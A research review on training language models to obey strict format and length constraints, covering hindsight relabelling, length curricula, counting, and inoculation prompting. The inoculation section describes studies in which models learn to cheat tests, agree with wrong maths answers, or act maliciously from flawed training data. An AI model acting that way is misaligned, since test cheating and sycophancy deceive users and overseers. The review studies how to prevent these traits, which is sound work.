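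In three of the runs, for each prompt with *N* constraints, the researchers added *N* shortened versions to the training set. Depending on the run, each version dropped one constraint, kept a random selection, or kept only one. In a separate method, CC-OPD, the student received only full prompts, but the teacher scored each answer under both full and shortened ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFBench | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Qwen3-4B, IFBench |
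|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts only | 70.7 | 22.8 | 84.8 | 29.8 |
| Added prompts lacking one constraint | 72.1 | 23.7 | 84.3 | 29.6 |
| Added prompts with a random selection | 72.7 | 24.4 | 82.8 | 29.9 |
| Added prompts with one constraint only | 72.5 | 25.6 | 82.7 | 31.6 |
| CC-OPD | 76.0 | 28.2 | 86.1 | 37.6 |

Adding shortened prompts made little difference overall. Averages over the seven benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of training on full prompts only. Prompts in HIR-16K have about seven constraints on average, so shortened versions made up roughly seven eighths of the enlarged training sets. Zheng and colleagues report these runs and the full-prompt run after the same number of steps, with the same number of prompts per step, so the students with added prompts trained on full prompts only about an eighth as often. They still obeyed nearly as well. The clearest drop was about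 two points on IFEval for Qwen3-4B in two of the three runs.

Like scores on IFEval, scores on MulDimIF, which includes prompts with many constraints, hardly moved. They went from 69.5 to between 69.0 and 69.3 for the smaller student, and from 74.0 to between 72.5 and 74.9 for the larger. This counts against one possible explanation for the IFEval result, which is that IFEval is a lenient test of this kind of loosening. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints, so a shortened training prompt may resemble them more than a full one does.

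The teacher is a more serious complication because it had learned from strict prompts and scored every token, so a student could pick up strict habits from it even while practising on looser prompts. Some full prompts also remained throughout. The experiment suggests that a model can tolerate a great deal of matched deletion when a strict teacher guides it, but this may not hold for a model that learns only from its own rewards.

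CC-OPD made much better use of shortened prompts. For each constraint *i* and each token *t*, the teacher computes how much the constraint changes the token's log-probability:

δᵢ(t) = log P(token *t* | full prompt) − log P(token *t* | prompt without constraint *i*)

For example, a student might write five bullets about cycling and begin a sixth. A good teacher assigns this token a low probability when the prompt says "exactly five bullets" but quite a high one when that constraint is dropped, so δ is negative. The method adds up the δ values for all the constraints, limits the total to between −5 and 5, doubles it and adds it to the student's reward. This penalizes the student at the token where the sixth bullet starts.

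CC-OPD raised the seven-benchmark average from 47.6 to 51.4 for the smaller student and from 61.9 to 64.3 for the larger. Zheng and colleagues used IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF to choose the method's settings, but CC-OPD also beat ordinary distillation on the other four benchmarks for both students. A simpler version that compared the full prompt with one without any constraints averaged 50.5 for the smaller student, so most of that student's gain did not depend on removing constraints one at a time.

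These results fit the two-level reading of HiR. Shortened prompts helped little as extra training examples, but they did help when training contrasted them with full prompts for the same answer. Neither study proves that this contrast explains HiR's gains, because HiR also supplies rewarded answers that the baselines lack.

### Shortening prompts in advance

A developer can also remove constraints before the model writes anything. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) built a curriculum this way. They started with 3,000 instructions, used GPT-4o to add constraints, and split the results into five levels. Level 1 prompts have only the first constraint, level 2 prompts have the first two, and so on. The reward gives partial credit. Code scores each hard constraint as 0 or 1, and a small reward model gives a probability for each soft one.

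In Ren and colleagues' curriculum, the loosening is temporary because the constraints missing from each instruction return at later levels. The model's mistakes don't affect which constraint is missing. HiR mixes full and shortened prompts throughout training, and the constraints it deletes depend on the model's answer.

The curriculum helped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7 with the full method. When Ren and colleagues trained the model directly on the multi-constraint prompts, it scored 4.0 points lower on IFEval and 1.9 to 3.6 points lower on four other benchmarks. However, the IFEval figures use loose scoring, so a response can pass despite an unwanted first or last line. The four easier levels also contain about 80% of the curriculum's prompts, so some of the benefit may come from additional practice rather than from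 starting with fewer constraints.

Ren and colleagues used the same deletions to train the reward model for soft constraints. They labelled an answer as meeting a constraint if the prompt included it, and as failing if the constraint had been deleted. Some of these labels must be wrong, since a model may write in a friendly style without being told to. The labels still agreed closely with human annotations, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Strict formats that code can check don't need labels inferred this way.

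### What if the rewritten prompt is wrong?

HiR relies on knowing which constraints an answer met. If a verifier wrongly passes an answer, that answer is paired with a rewritten prompt that keeps a constraint it breaks. About 38% of the constraints in HIR-16K are soft and depend on a judging model, so some such errors are likely. Bullet counts and JSON are safer because code checks them.

Earlier research on robots and simulated agents offers some evidence on how much such errors matter. Hindsight relabelling began with agents that had to reach a position in space. If an agent ended up somewhere else, the training procedure recorded that place as its goal and counted the attempt as a success. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to written instructions. Its agent moved around a small grid of objects and received commands such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball."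 When the agent picked up the wrong object, a second neural network wrote an instruction that matched what the agent had done.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With perfect relabelling, it soon reached 40%, and it did nearly as well with the learned relabeller, even though the relabeller's accuracy never rose above 78%. The agent also reached 40% quickly when it received partial credit of 0.25 for each matching property, so relabelling had no clear advantage over partial credit there.

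Cideron and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the relabelled instructions. When each of an object's four attributes had a 50% chance of being wrong, only about one instruction in sixteen was entirely correct, yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. A partly wrong instruction could still point to the right object because, on average, fewer than two attributes were enough to identify an object in the grid. This tolerance may not extend to strict formats, because when an instruction gives the wrong bullet count, its other details don't indicate the right one.

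The grid experiment also rewrites prompts differently from HiR. It might replace a command for a tiny light blue ball with one for a large dark green key, which is just as specific. HiR can only remove demands, so its rewritten prompts are always looser than the originals.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) applied relabelling to language models before HiR, but used supervised learning. For example, a middling answer could be paired with an instruction to give a middling answer. More recent methods add checks on the new instruction. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision-language model watches a robot's failed attempt and describes what it did. A separate query then checks whether the attempt matches the description, and a poor match earns little or no reward. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs by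 language-model agents. It classes constraint violations as minor errors and asks for a strictly factual account of what the agent achieved. A developer who needs exact formats might not consider those violations minor.

### Training on answers without any prompt

The most extreme form of deletion removes the whole prompt, including the task. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two pre-trained models on the answers from 1,030 examples, leaving each prompt blank. In a blog post of the same name, Hewitt describes this as an extreme case of poor instructions and recalls expecting it to fail.

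Training models on answers alone, without the prompts, worked surprisingly well. A judging model compared their answers with those of models trained on the same examples with the prompts included, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the comparisons before this answer-only training and 43.3% after it. OLMo-7B won 4.7% before and 43.7% after.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models learn to connect instructions with suitable answers during pre-training. Before any further training, Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer 80.4% of the time. Training on answers alone makes answer-like text more probable in general, and the existing connection lets the model match its answer to the instruction. The researchers also considered whether the answers revealed their prompts by repeating them. Slightly under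 10% of answers began with such repetition, but removing it barely changed OLMo-7B's win rate.

This experiment provides little evidence about strict formats. The judge chose the better answer overall without checking each constraint, so a list of six good bullets could beat a list of five.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models on answers alone, then tested them on InFoBench, which splits each instruction into separate yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of requirements after answer-only training and 77% after training with prompts. Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%, respectively. These scores are averages over content, style and format requirements, so they do not give a rate of exact compliance. But small losses on each requirement add up, because InFoBench instructions have 4.5 requirements on average. If failures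 were independent, Llama's chance of meeting them all would be about 19% after answer-only training, compared with about 31% after training with prompts.

In one of An and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to write five exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The model trained with prompts did this correctly, but the answer-only model put the keywords before each question and separated them with commas. Although a teacher could still use the questions, a program that relies on the semicolons would fail. Human evaluators found 90% of answers from the answer-only Gemma-2-9B models acceptable, so general ratings can hide errors like these.

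*LIMA* (2023) took the opposite approach, adding constrained prompts to a training set that had very few. The model, trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, answered many questions well but was unreliable when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six examples with format constraints, including a product page with three named sections and a set of questions and answers about an article. They report great improvement on "a few questions with format constraints". The model could then write a marketing plan with five required headings, although none of the examples was a marketing plan.

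The evidence consists of two printed comparisons, with no pass rate and no test of exact counts or JSON. Both improved answers also begin with an introductory line, such as "Here are the main points from the text:", which the prompts allowed but a ban on other text would not. LIMA suggests that a handful of constrained prompts can restore a model's general tendency to follow a requested layout, but it doesn't show how many such prompts a model would need to follow a strict format every time.

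## Does practice with loose length limits teach exact counts?

A developer can loosen a length limit instead of deleting it, so that the model still practises obeying limits, though not tight ones. Pyatkin and colleagues ran the closest direct test of whether this practice carries over to tighter limits.

### Wide ranges and vague demands

Researchers trained three versions of Tülu-3-8B-DPO with IF-RLVR, changing only the numbers in the constraints. The disjoint version used numbers outside the test range, such as maximums of 20 to 40 sentences for a test range of 1 to 20. The wider version used a range that extended beyond the test range but included it, and the third version used the test range itself. The disjoint version consistently scored lowest on IFEval. The wider version did about as well as the version trained on the test range, and often better.

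The disjoint result probably occurs because a generous limit rarely affects the reward. If a model normally writes 12 sentences, all its answers to "at most 30 sentences" pass. When every answer gets the same reward, GRPO gives no training signal, so the model doesn't learn to attend to the number. Under "at most 8", only the shorter answers pass, so the rewards differ and GRPO has a signal to train on.

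Looseness may not explain the whole gap, because the disjoint numbers were also unfamiliar. The researchers changed every variable, and a higher number makes a constraint such as "at least N words" stricter, not looser. Similarly, *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) reports that an older technique, which gives the model a signal of how much length remains, works for lengths within the training range but fails outside it.

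A wider range varies the number across prompts, but each prompt still names one number and the verifier still enforces it. An answer of eight sentences fails "at most 7" whether the other prompts in the training set go up to 20 or 40. A vaguer demand, such as "about 7 sentences" or "five to nine", accepts more answers to the same prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test that kind of loosening, so their good result for wider ranges doesn't mean that vague prompts are harmless. They also scored the models on IFEval, which never asks for an exact number of words or sentences, so the experiment shows transfer between limits but doesn't test transfer to exact counts.

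### Why a tolerant check teaches little precision

A made-up example shows how much harder it is to hit an exact word count than to land within a range. Suppose a model is asked for 200 words and the lengths of its answers are normally distributed around 200. The table gives the share of answers that would pass a check with a 10% tolerance (180 to 220 words) and the share with exactly 200 words.

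| Standard deviation | Within 10% of the target | Exactly 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 68% | 2% |
| 10 words | 95% | 4% |
| 5 words | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| 1 word | 100% | 38% |
| 0.3 words | 100% | 90% |

When answer lengths have a standard deviation of 10, a tolerant verifier accepts nearly every answer. If the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, all 16 pass almost half the time, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Once the standard deviation falls to 5, nearly every group passes in full and training stalls, although 92% of answers still miss the exact count. An exact verifier rejects all 16 answers about half the time at a standard deviation of 10, which also provides no training signal, and it would almost never reward a less accurate model.

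Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025) found much the same pattern in a real experiment. In *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, they trained Llama-3.2-1B to summarise news articles in 50 to 150 words. The prompts mixed five kinds of limit: "exactly", "about", "within", "more than" and "between". For "about", the verifier allowed a 10% margin. They compared a pass-or-fail reward with three graded ones, which penalise an answer more the further it falls outside the permitted range. Two of the graded rewards also penalise answers that meet a one-sided limit but are far from it.

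| Reward | "About N words": within 10% | "Exactly N words": exact hits | "Exactly N words": average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 0.5% | 37.2 words |
| Pass or fail | 23.5% | 1.0% | 25.5 words |
| Graded, flat within the range | 77.0% | 8.0% | 6.1 words |
| Graded by closeness, exponential | 79.5% | 4.5% | 5.6 words |
| Graded by closeness, linear | 82.5% | 5.0% | 6.7 words |

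The graded rewards made the model good at following "about" prompts but left it poor at following "exactly" prompts. If misses are normally distributed, an average miss of six words implies about 5% exact hits, so the results are roughly what scatter alone would produce. The differences between the three graded rewards on "exactly" prompts are too small to rank them, since each percentage comes from 200 prompts and one training run. The training set also included "exactly" prompts, so the experiment didn't test loose practice alone. Even with those prompts, a model of this size learned to come close to the requested count but not to hit it reliably.

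The "within" prompts show another difference between writing close to a limit and obeying it. Before training, the model met 99.0% of these upper limits, mostly by writing well below them. The exponential reward for closeness taught it to write nearer the limit, and compliance fell to 61.5%. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024) had used a reward that is flat inside the permitted range, so answers within that range do not update the model. The model can then stay well below the limit, which suits a hard cap but gives no practice at hitting an exact number.

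### Starting loose and tightening

Training can start with a tolerance that the model often meets and then narrow it. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, tested this idea with upper limits. Their language models solved arithmetic word problems and earned a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and the solution stayed within a token limit. The final limit for each problem was a percentage of the length of the original model's own solution.

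The method, CurlTraC, sets the training budget for each problem from the model's recent attempts at it. A binary search finds the smallest budget, no lower than the final one, under which at least half of those attempts would have succeeded. If the model succeeds less than half the time even without a limit, the target becomes its highest attainable success rate. As solutions get shorter, the budget shrinks toward its final value. The search reuses attempts from ordinary training, so it needs no extra sampling.

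The researchers also analysed a simple case mathematically. An agent walks down a binary tree of depth *H*, turning left or right at each level, and only the leftmost path meets the final budget. An agent that turns at random finds that path with probability 1/2ᴴ (1 in 4,096 at a depth of 12), so training on the strict budget from the start takes about 2ᴴ attempts. With gradual tightening, the number of attempts grows only as *H*³.

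The experiments covered such a tree, two grid worlds with lava to avoid, and two sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. CurlTraC did better than all the baselines under the final budgets. These included a fixed exponential schedule, a softer reward that trades accuracy against length, and budgets drawn at random for each attempt. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on SVAMP, run on an Apple laptop chip, show the main differences:

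| Training | Correct at any length | Correct and within budget | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% | 138 tokens |
| None, but prompted to answer directly | 60% | 9% | 104 tokens |
| No budget | 91% | 0% | 121 tokens |
| Final budget from the start | 61% | 61% | 5 tokens |
| CurlTraC | 74% | 74% | 3 tokens |

Training only with loose length budgets did not teach the model to meet the strict budget, but starting with loose budgets and tightening them gave better results than using the strict budget from the start. With random budgets, rewards rose during training, but the gains didn't carry over to the strict test, and solutions stayed longer than the final budgets allowed.

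That seems to conflict with Pyatkin and colleagues' good result for wide ranges. The probable explanation is that their prompts stated the limit, so the model could respond differently to a tight one. Tzannetos and colleagues kept the budget out of the prompt and changed only the reward, which makes their method a form of lenient grading. Without the budget in the prompt, a model can learn only one habit for all budgets.

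An upper limit on tokens also differs from an exact count because a shorter answer always meets the limit. The same schedule could narrow a tolerance around an exact count. In the 200-word example with a standard deviation of 10, half the answers fall within about 7 words of the target, so training would start with that margin and reduce it as the lengths varied less. Tzannetos and colleagues did not try this, and it could work only if the model can learn to count that precisely.

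### Which lengths and limits models miss

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how the same models handle exact length targets and one-sided limits. The benchmark combines 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including question answering, summarising, reasoning and creative writing, with ten lengths and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). The lengths double from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on 26 models.

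The score for "equal to" depends on the relative deviation *d*, which is the answer's length minus the target, divided by the target:

- score = 100 × e^(5*d*) if the answer is too short
- score = 100 × e^(−2*d*) if it is too long or exactly right

For a target of 200 words, an answer of 190 words scores 78 and one of 210 scores 90. A model could score 90 without ever hitting the target, so these scores measure closeness rather than exact compliance. The "at most" and "at least" scores use similar formulas.

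| Model | "Equal to" | "At most" | "At least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 97.6 | 71.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on "at most" instructions but much lower on "equal to" instructions. Success with upper limits is therefore almost no evidence that a model can control length.

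Models scored lowest on long targets. For targets up to 128 words, o3-mini scored above 80 on "equal to" instructions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70 while Gemini fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored over 40.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran several more tests to look for causes. When asked, models often misreported the length of their own answers. They tended to write too much for short targets while underestimating the length, and too little for long targets while overestimating it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction. Longer input texts hurt performance in 21 of the 26 models. When the target was 8,192 words, models avoided the task in more than 10% of answers on average, for instance by stopping early or refusing. Only the poor self-reports bear directly on counting, because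 the other problems would harm a long answer even if the model could count perfectly.

### Why counting is hard

A language model produces tokens, which often don't coincide with words, and has no built-in word counter, so it must infer the running total from the text so far. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models their own summaries and asked how long the summaries were. The errors grew with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B judged word counts much better than token counts, and it also obeyed word targets better than token targets.

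Models can now reliably count the items in very short lists they read. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so with 100% accuracy. Letters inside words are harder to count, because a token usually hides them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small open models counted letters about as accurately as random guessing would.

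Even strong models lose count on longer sequences. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models rows of identical symbols separated by a delimiter, such as a comma, and asked for the exact number. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it is right more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to the limit and then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. A model that loses track at 89 symbols seems unlikely to keep an exact silent tally of 200 words, although counting symbols in a prompt is a different task from writing a set number of words.

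Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of six open models. A simple linear readout of the early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, but the readout became less accurate toward the output. Past the counting limit, the early signal still rose with the true count, while the signal in the last layer fell. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also traces a counting failure to how information is routed inside the model. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be in using a count that the model has already partly formed.

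Training experiments point the same way. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used a graded reward for a target of *c* words and an answer of *L* words:

reward = max(0, 1 − |*L* − *c*| / *c*)

An answer of 190 words to a 200-word prompt scores 0.95, and one of 199 scores 0.995. GRPO rescales the score differences within each group of answers, so one word can matter when all the scores are close. The researchers added a second exercise that had the model count the words in its own answers. Like HiR, this exercise reuses failed answers, but it turns them into counting questions instead of rewriting the original prompts.

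For Qwen2.5-7B, the average deviation on LIFEBench's "equal to" targets fell from 31.0% to 17.2% with the length reward alone, and to 10.8% with the reward and counting practice together. Counting practice alone, which teaches a model to recognise a length, hardly changed the LIFEBench scores of any of the four models tested. SFT on the same length-limited data raised the deviation to 60.1%. Zhang, Du and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT shows the model no failures to contrast with successes, and because long answers dominate its training signal.

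The gains also came from strict prompts with a stated target, not from loose ones. A 10.8% deviation from a 200-word target is still about 22 words.

### Counting in the open

Models can avoid much of this difficulty by writing down the count. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to print a descending number before each word to show how many words remained. They compared this with simply asking for an exact number of words, using targets from 1 to 1,000.

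| Model | Exact hits, plain request | Exact hits, visible countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

With the countdown instruction and no training, GPT-4.1 went from almost never hitting the target length to hitting it almost every time. Length also matters, since the same model matched the length of a short reference summary 72.3% of the time with a plain request. A program must strip out the countdown numbers before anyone uses the text, and on a set of varied requests the judged quality of GPT-4.1's answers fell by almost a point. Letting the model write a free draft first recovered much of that loss, though fewer answers hit the exact length. The instruction also worked badly for some models. When o4-mini failed with the countdown, it sometimes refused or stopped after a few numbers, and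 its average deviation rose from 4% to 48%.

Reasoning models can do something similar in their reasoning. With a plain request, o4-mini was exact 41.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 14.1%, compared with 0.7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft an answer in its reasoning, count the words and revise, although this helped only partly with short targets and failed with long ones. By contrast, Dai and Fan found no median gain from reasoning in 77 pairs of model settings, even though the reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The results probably differ because a model can number the distinct words of a draft and find its place again, but it can't tell identical symbols apart.

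A tool can also do the counting. Xiao and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and inserted the current total from an external counter. On short biographies, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with exactly the requested number of sentences rose from 26.4% to 97.9%, and the share within 10 words of a word target rose from 8.6% to 73.7%. Word counts improved less, which makes sense because the model received the total only between sentences and still had to estimate the length of the last one.

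They then made training data for this method by adjusting prompts to fit existing answers. They set each word target within five words of the answer's actual length but kept sentence targets exact, so most of the word-count pairs were slightly mismatched. Their measure of a precise match allows 10 words either way, so it would not detect any loss of exactness this caused.

Using a predictor of the remaining length to guide token choice has been less precise. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports that this method cut Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from 71% to 44% on a version of LIFEBench that counts tokens.

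Recent models still differ greatly in how well they obey even a loose upper limit. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, capped written briefs at 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the cap in 27 of 30 briefs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 39 of 50, while GPT-6 Astra never did in 50. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a cap, so it clearly responded to the limit. But it complied by writing briefs of 2,146 to 2,504 words, at least 496 under the cap, and an exact target would not allow that margin.

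## What happens when the training prompt asks for something the answer does not do, or should not do?

Deleting a constraint or widening its range makes a training prompt less demanding, but a developer can also add a request that the deployment prompt won't contain. If the training answer does what the added request asks, the request can stop the model from learning to behave that way unprompted. If the answer doesn't, the model is trained to disobey. Most of the research covers the first case and studies harmful traits, but several experiments use capital letters or the language of the answer, which are close to format constraints.

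### Inoculation prompting

Suppose a developer has thousands of good five-bullet lists that all begin with "Sure, here they are:". SFT on these lists with ordinary prompts would teach the model to write that line everywhere. Inoculation prompting keeps the answers unchanged and adds a request for the unwanted line to every training prompt, such as "Begin with a friendly opening line". At deployment the developer drops the request, and the model should stop writing the line.

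Two groups published the technique in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four kinds of flawed data. In one test, they trained the pre-trained model Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that returned the expected result for a single test case without solving the problem, and added a request for this kind of cheating to the training prompts. Although all the training solutions were cheats, with two of the four requests they tried, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

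The wording of the request mattered a lot. In another test, a model learned from conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right, so it learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this effect, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the request much less effective. Requests to praise the user made the model praise users less, but mostly didn't stop it agreeing with wrong answers. A developer therefore has to ask for the flaw itself, because asking for something that merely accompanies it may not work.

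### The usual explanation

SFT changes a model more when the model predicts the training answer badly. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. Suppose the model starts with a friendly line 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when the prompt requests one. Treating the line as a single token gives:

| Training prompt | Probability of the line | Loss | Push toward the line |
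|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| With the request | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The last column is 1 − *p*, the size of the gradient on the score that the model converts into the token's probability. When the prompt includes the request, training pushes the model toward the line only about a tenth as hard. A real opening line has several tokens, but most of the loss falls on the first because the rest are easy to predict after "Sure".

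Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain their results by proposing that the request makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour across all prompts. To test this, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice." and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training, because the model had to connect the prompt with the trait already.

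Wichers and colleagues put the same idea into an equation. They assume that training brings the trait, under the training prompt, to the level found in the training answers. The effect under an ordinary prompt is then:

change = *k* × (level in the training answers − level the training prompt already produces)

*k* measures how much of the change carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. Suppose all the training answers have the opening line and *k* is 1. If the training prompt doesn't request the line, the change is 1 − 0.05, so the line goes from 5% of answers to 100%. If it does, the change is 1 − 0.9, so the line rises only to 15%. Wichers and colleagues measured *k* for GPT-4.1 mini across 32 combinations of training answers, requests and traits, and it was usually close to 1.

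In one of those tests, the training answers were both playful and brief, and the added request asked for brevity. The resulting model was almost as playful as one trained without the request but hardly any briefer than before training. The method worked badly when the training answers were empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

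The equation predicts that a request should work better the more strongly it already elicits the trait. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four of five cases, with values between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen2-7B on the programming data, where none of the requests made the untrained model cheat, yet they still protected it from learning to cheat during training. A weaker initial push toward cheating can't explain that result. Perhaps the model learned the connection between the request and cheating early in training, and a request that describes the behaviour is quicker to learn than an arbitrary name like Alice.

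*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss on malicious training answers, which averaged 3.70 per token. Requests for malice lowered the loss to 3.36, whereas it was 3.83 with neutral instructions. Adding a "malice" vector to the model's internal activity during training protected the model about as well as the requests did, but raised the loss to 3.97. The lower loss with requests for malice fits the usual explanation of inoculation prompting, but a method can protect a model without lowering the loss.

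### Asking for Spanish and learning capitals

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Each training example also had a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which read "You always speak in Spanish." When tested on varied chat prompts without this instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

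The method also worked when the traits appeared in separate examples. After training on an equal mixture of Spanish and French answers, the model wrote Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the training prompts for only the Spanish examples asked for Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

This result would be convenient for the cycling data, because the model could learn the five bullets without the opening line. But Grant and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model on which Tan and colleagues had also reported success. They trained the model on its own Spanish replies to 4,681 harmless prompts, converted to capitals. Without an added request, the trained model scored 97.7 out of 100 for Spanish and wrote 97.2% of its letters in capitals. With "You always speak in Spanish." in the system prompt during training, the figures were 1.1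 and 2.5%, so the model learned neither trait. An irrelevant fact about the speed of light in the same position had almost no effect (96.6 and 97.0%).

Grant and colleagues then changed the data and the training procedure to find out why. The table shows what the model learned when the training prompt asked for Spanish. Without the request, every version scored above 97 for Spanish and at least 97% for capitals.

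| Training answers | Training procedure | Spanish score | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Grant and colleagues', loss on prompt and answer | 0.0 | 35% |
| Translations | The same, loss on the answer only | 0.0 | 92% |
| Translations | Tan and colleagues' | 0.0 | 98% |
| Model's own Spanish | Grant and colleagues', loss on prompt and answer | 1.1 | 2.5% |
| Model's own Spanish | Tan and colleagues' | 0.8 | 58% |

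For translated answers, the difference came mostly from which tokens counted toward the loss. Tan and colleagues trained on the answers alone, as is usual in SFT, while Grant and colleagues also trained on the prompts. Tan and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher and one pass through the data instead of three, but these and the remaining differences added only six points. The source of the answers mattered too, since even Tan and colleagues' procedure kept only 58% capitals when the model trained on its own Spanish.

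The reverse request, asking for capitals, was still unselective. It cut the Spanish score from 99.3 to 21.5 under Tan and colleagues' procedure, and Grant and colleagues could not explain why this differed from the original result.

They found similar side effects with answers that were both malicious and in capitals. Training prompts that asked only for capitals also kept the model from learning most of the malice, although it is unrelated to letter case. The model learned 18% of the malice it would otherwise have learned, compared with 79% under Tan and colleagues' procedure.

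For the cycling data, asking for the opening line during training might also stop the model from learning to write exactly five bullets. The risk is probably smaller when the loss covers only the answers and a person or another model wrote them. Capitals are an easier test than a bullet count, since a model that uses them 92% of the time has clearly learned the habit. However, a program that needs every letter in capitals would still reject many of that model's answers.

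### When the answers ignore the request

In all these experiments, the training answers followed the added request. Wichers and colleagues' equation makes a rather different prediction when they don't. Suppose the prompts request an opening line but none of the answers has one. If the request initially produces the line 90% of the time, training pushes that rate down to 0, the level in the training answers, so the model learns to ignore the request. The change under ordinary prompts is also negative, so the line becomes rarer there too.

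A mismatch between training prompts and answers could therefore improve obedience to one strict format while damaging obedience in general. A developer who wants bullets with no introduction might be pleased with a model that never writes introductions, but less pleased with one trained on prompts that asked for exactly five bullets and answers that contained six.

If only some of the answers ignore the request, SFT should teach partial obedience. Let *m* be the share that ignore it and *p* the model's probability of obeying. The average loss is:

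−(1 − *m*) ln *p* − *m* ln(1 − *p*)

If a fraction *m* of the training answers break the format their prompt asks for, the model fits the data best when it obeys with probability *p* = 1 − *m*. For example, if a fifth of the answers to "exactly five bullets" have some other number, the model that best fits the data obeys four times in five.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) observed almost exactly this pattern in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. Each of their six experiments paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In the experiment closest to formats, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on French answers in capitals, with the training prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS." They replaced up to half of the answers under such requests with versions that lacked the requested trait. The trait became weaker under the request in all six experiments, and on average its strength fell roughly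 in line with the share of training answers that still showed it. The wanted traits remained strong.

Mismatched pairs clearly weaken obedience to the request they contain. It is less clear whether they also weaken obedience to other requests. Wichers and colleagues ran the most relevant test, using IFEval. They added inoculation requests to data whose answers did not show the unwanted trait, then compared the results with training on the same data without the requests. Both conditions started from Qwen2-7B before any instruction training.

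One data set contained correct programming solutions, but the added requests asked for code that cheated. The other contained civil replies to posts from Change My View, a debate forum on Reddit, but the added requests asked for rude or harassing ones. The mismatch had no effect on the IFEval score for the code data but lowered it for the replies. Task performance did not fall significantly in either case, so a developer who checked only the quality of the replies would have missed the drop in IFEval.

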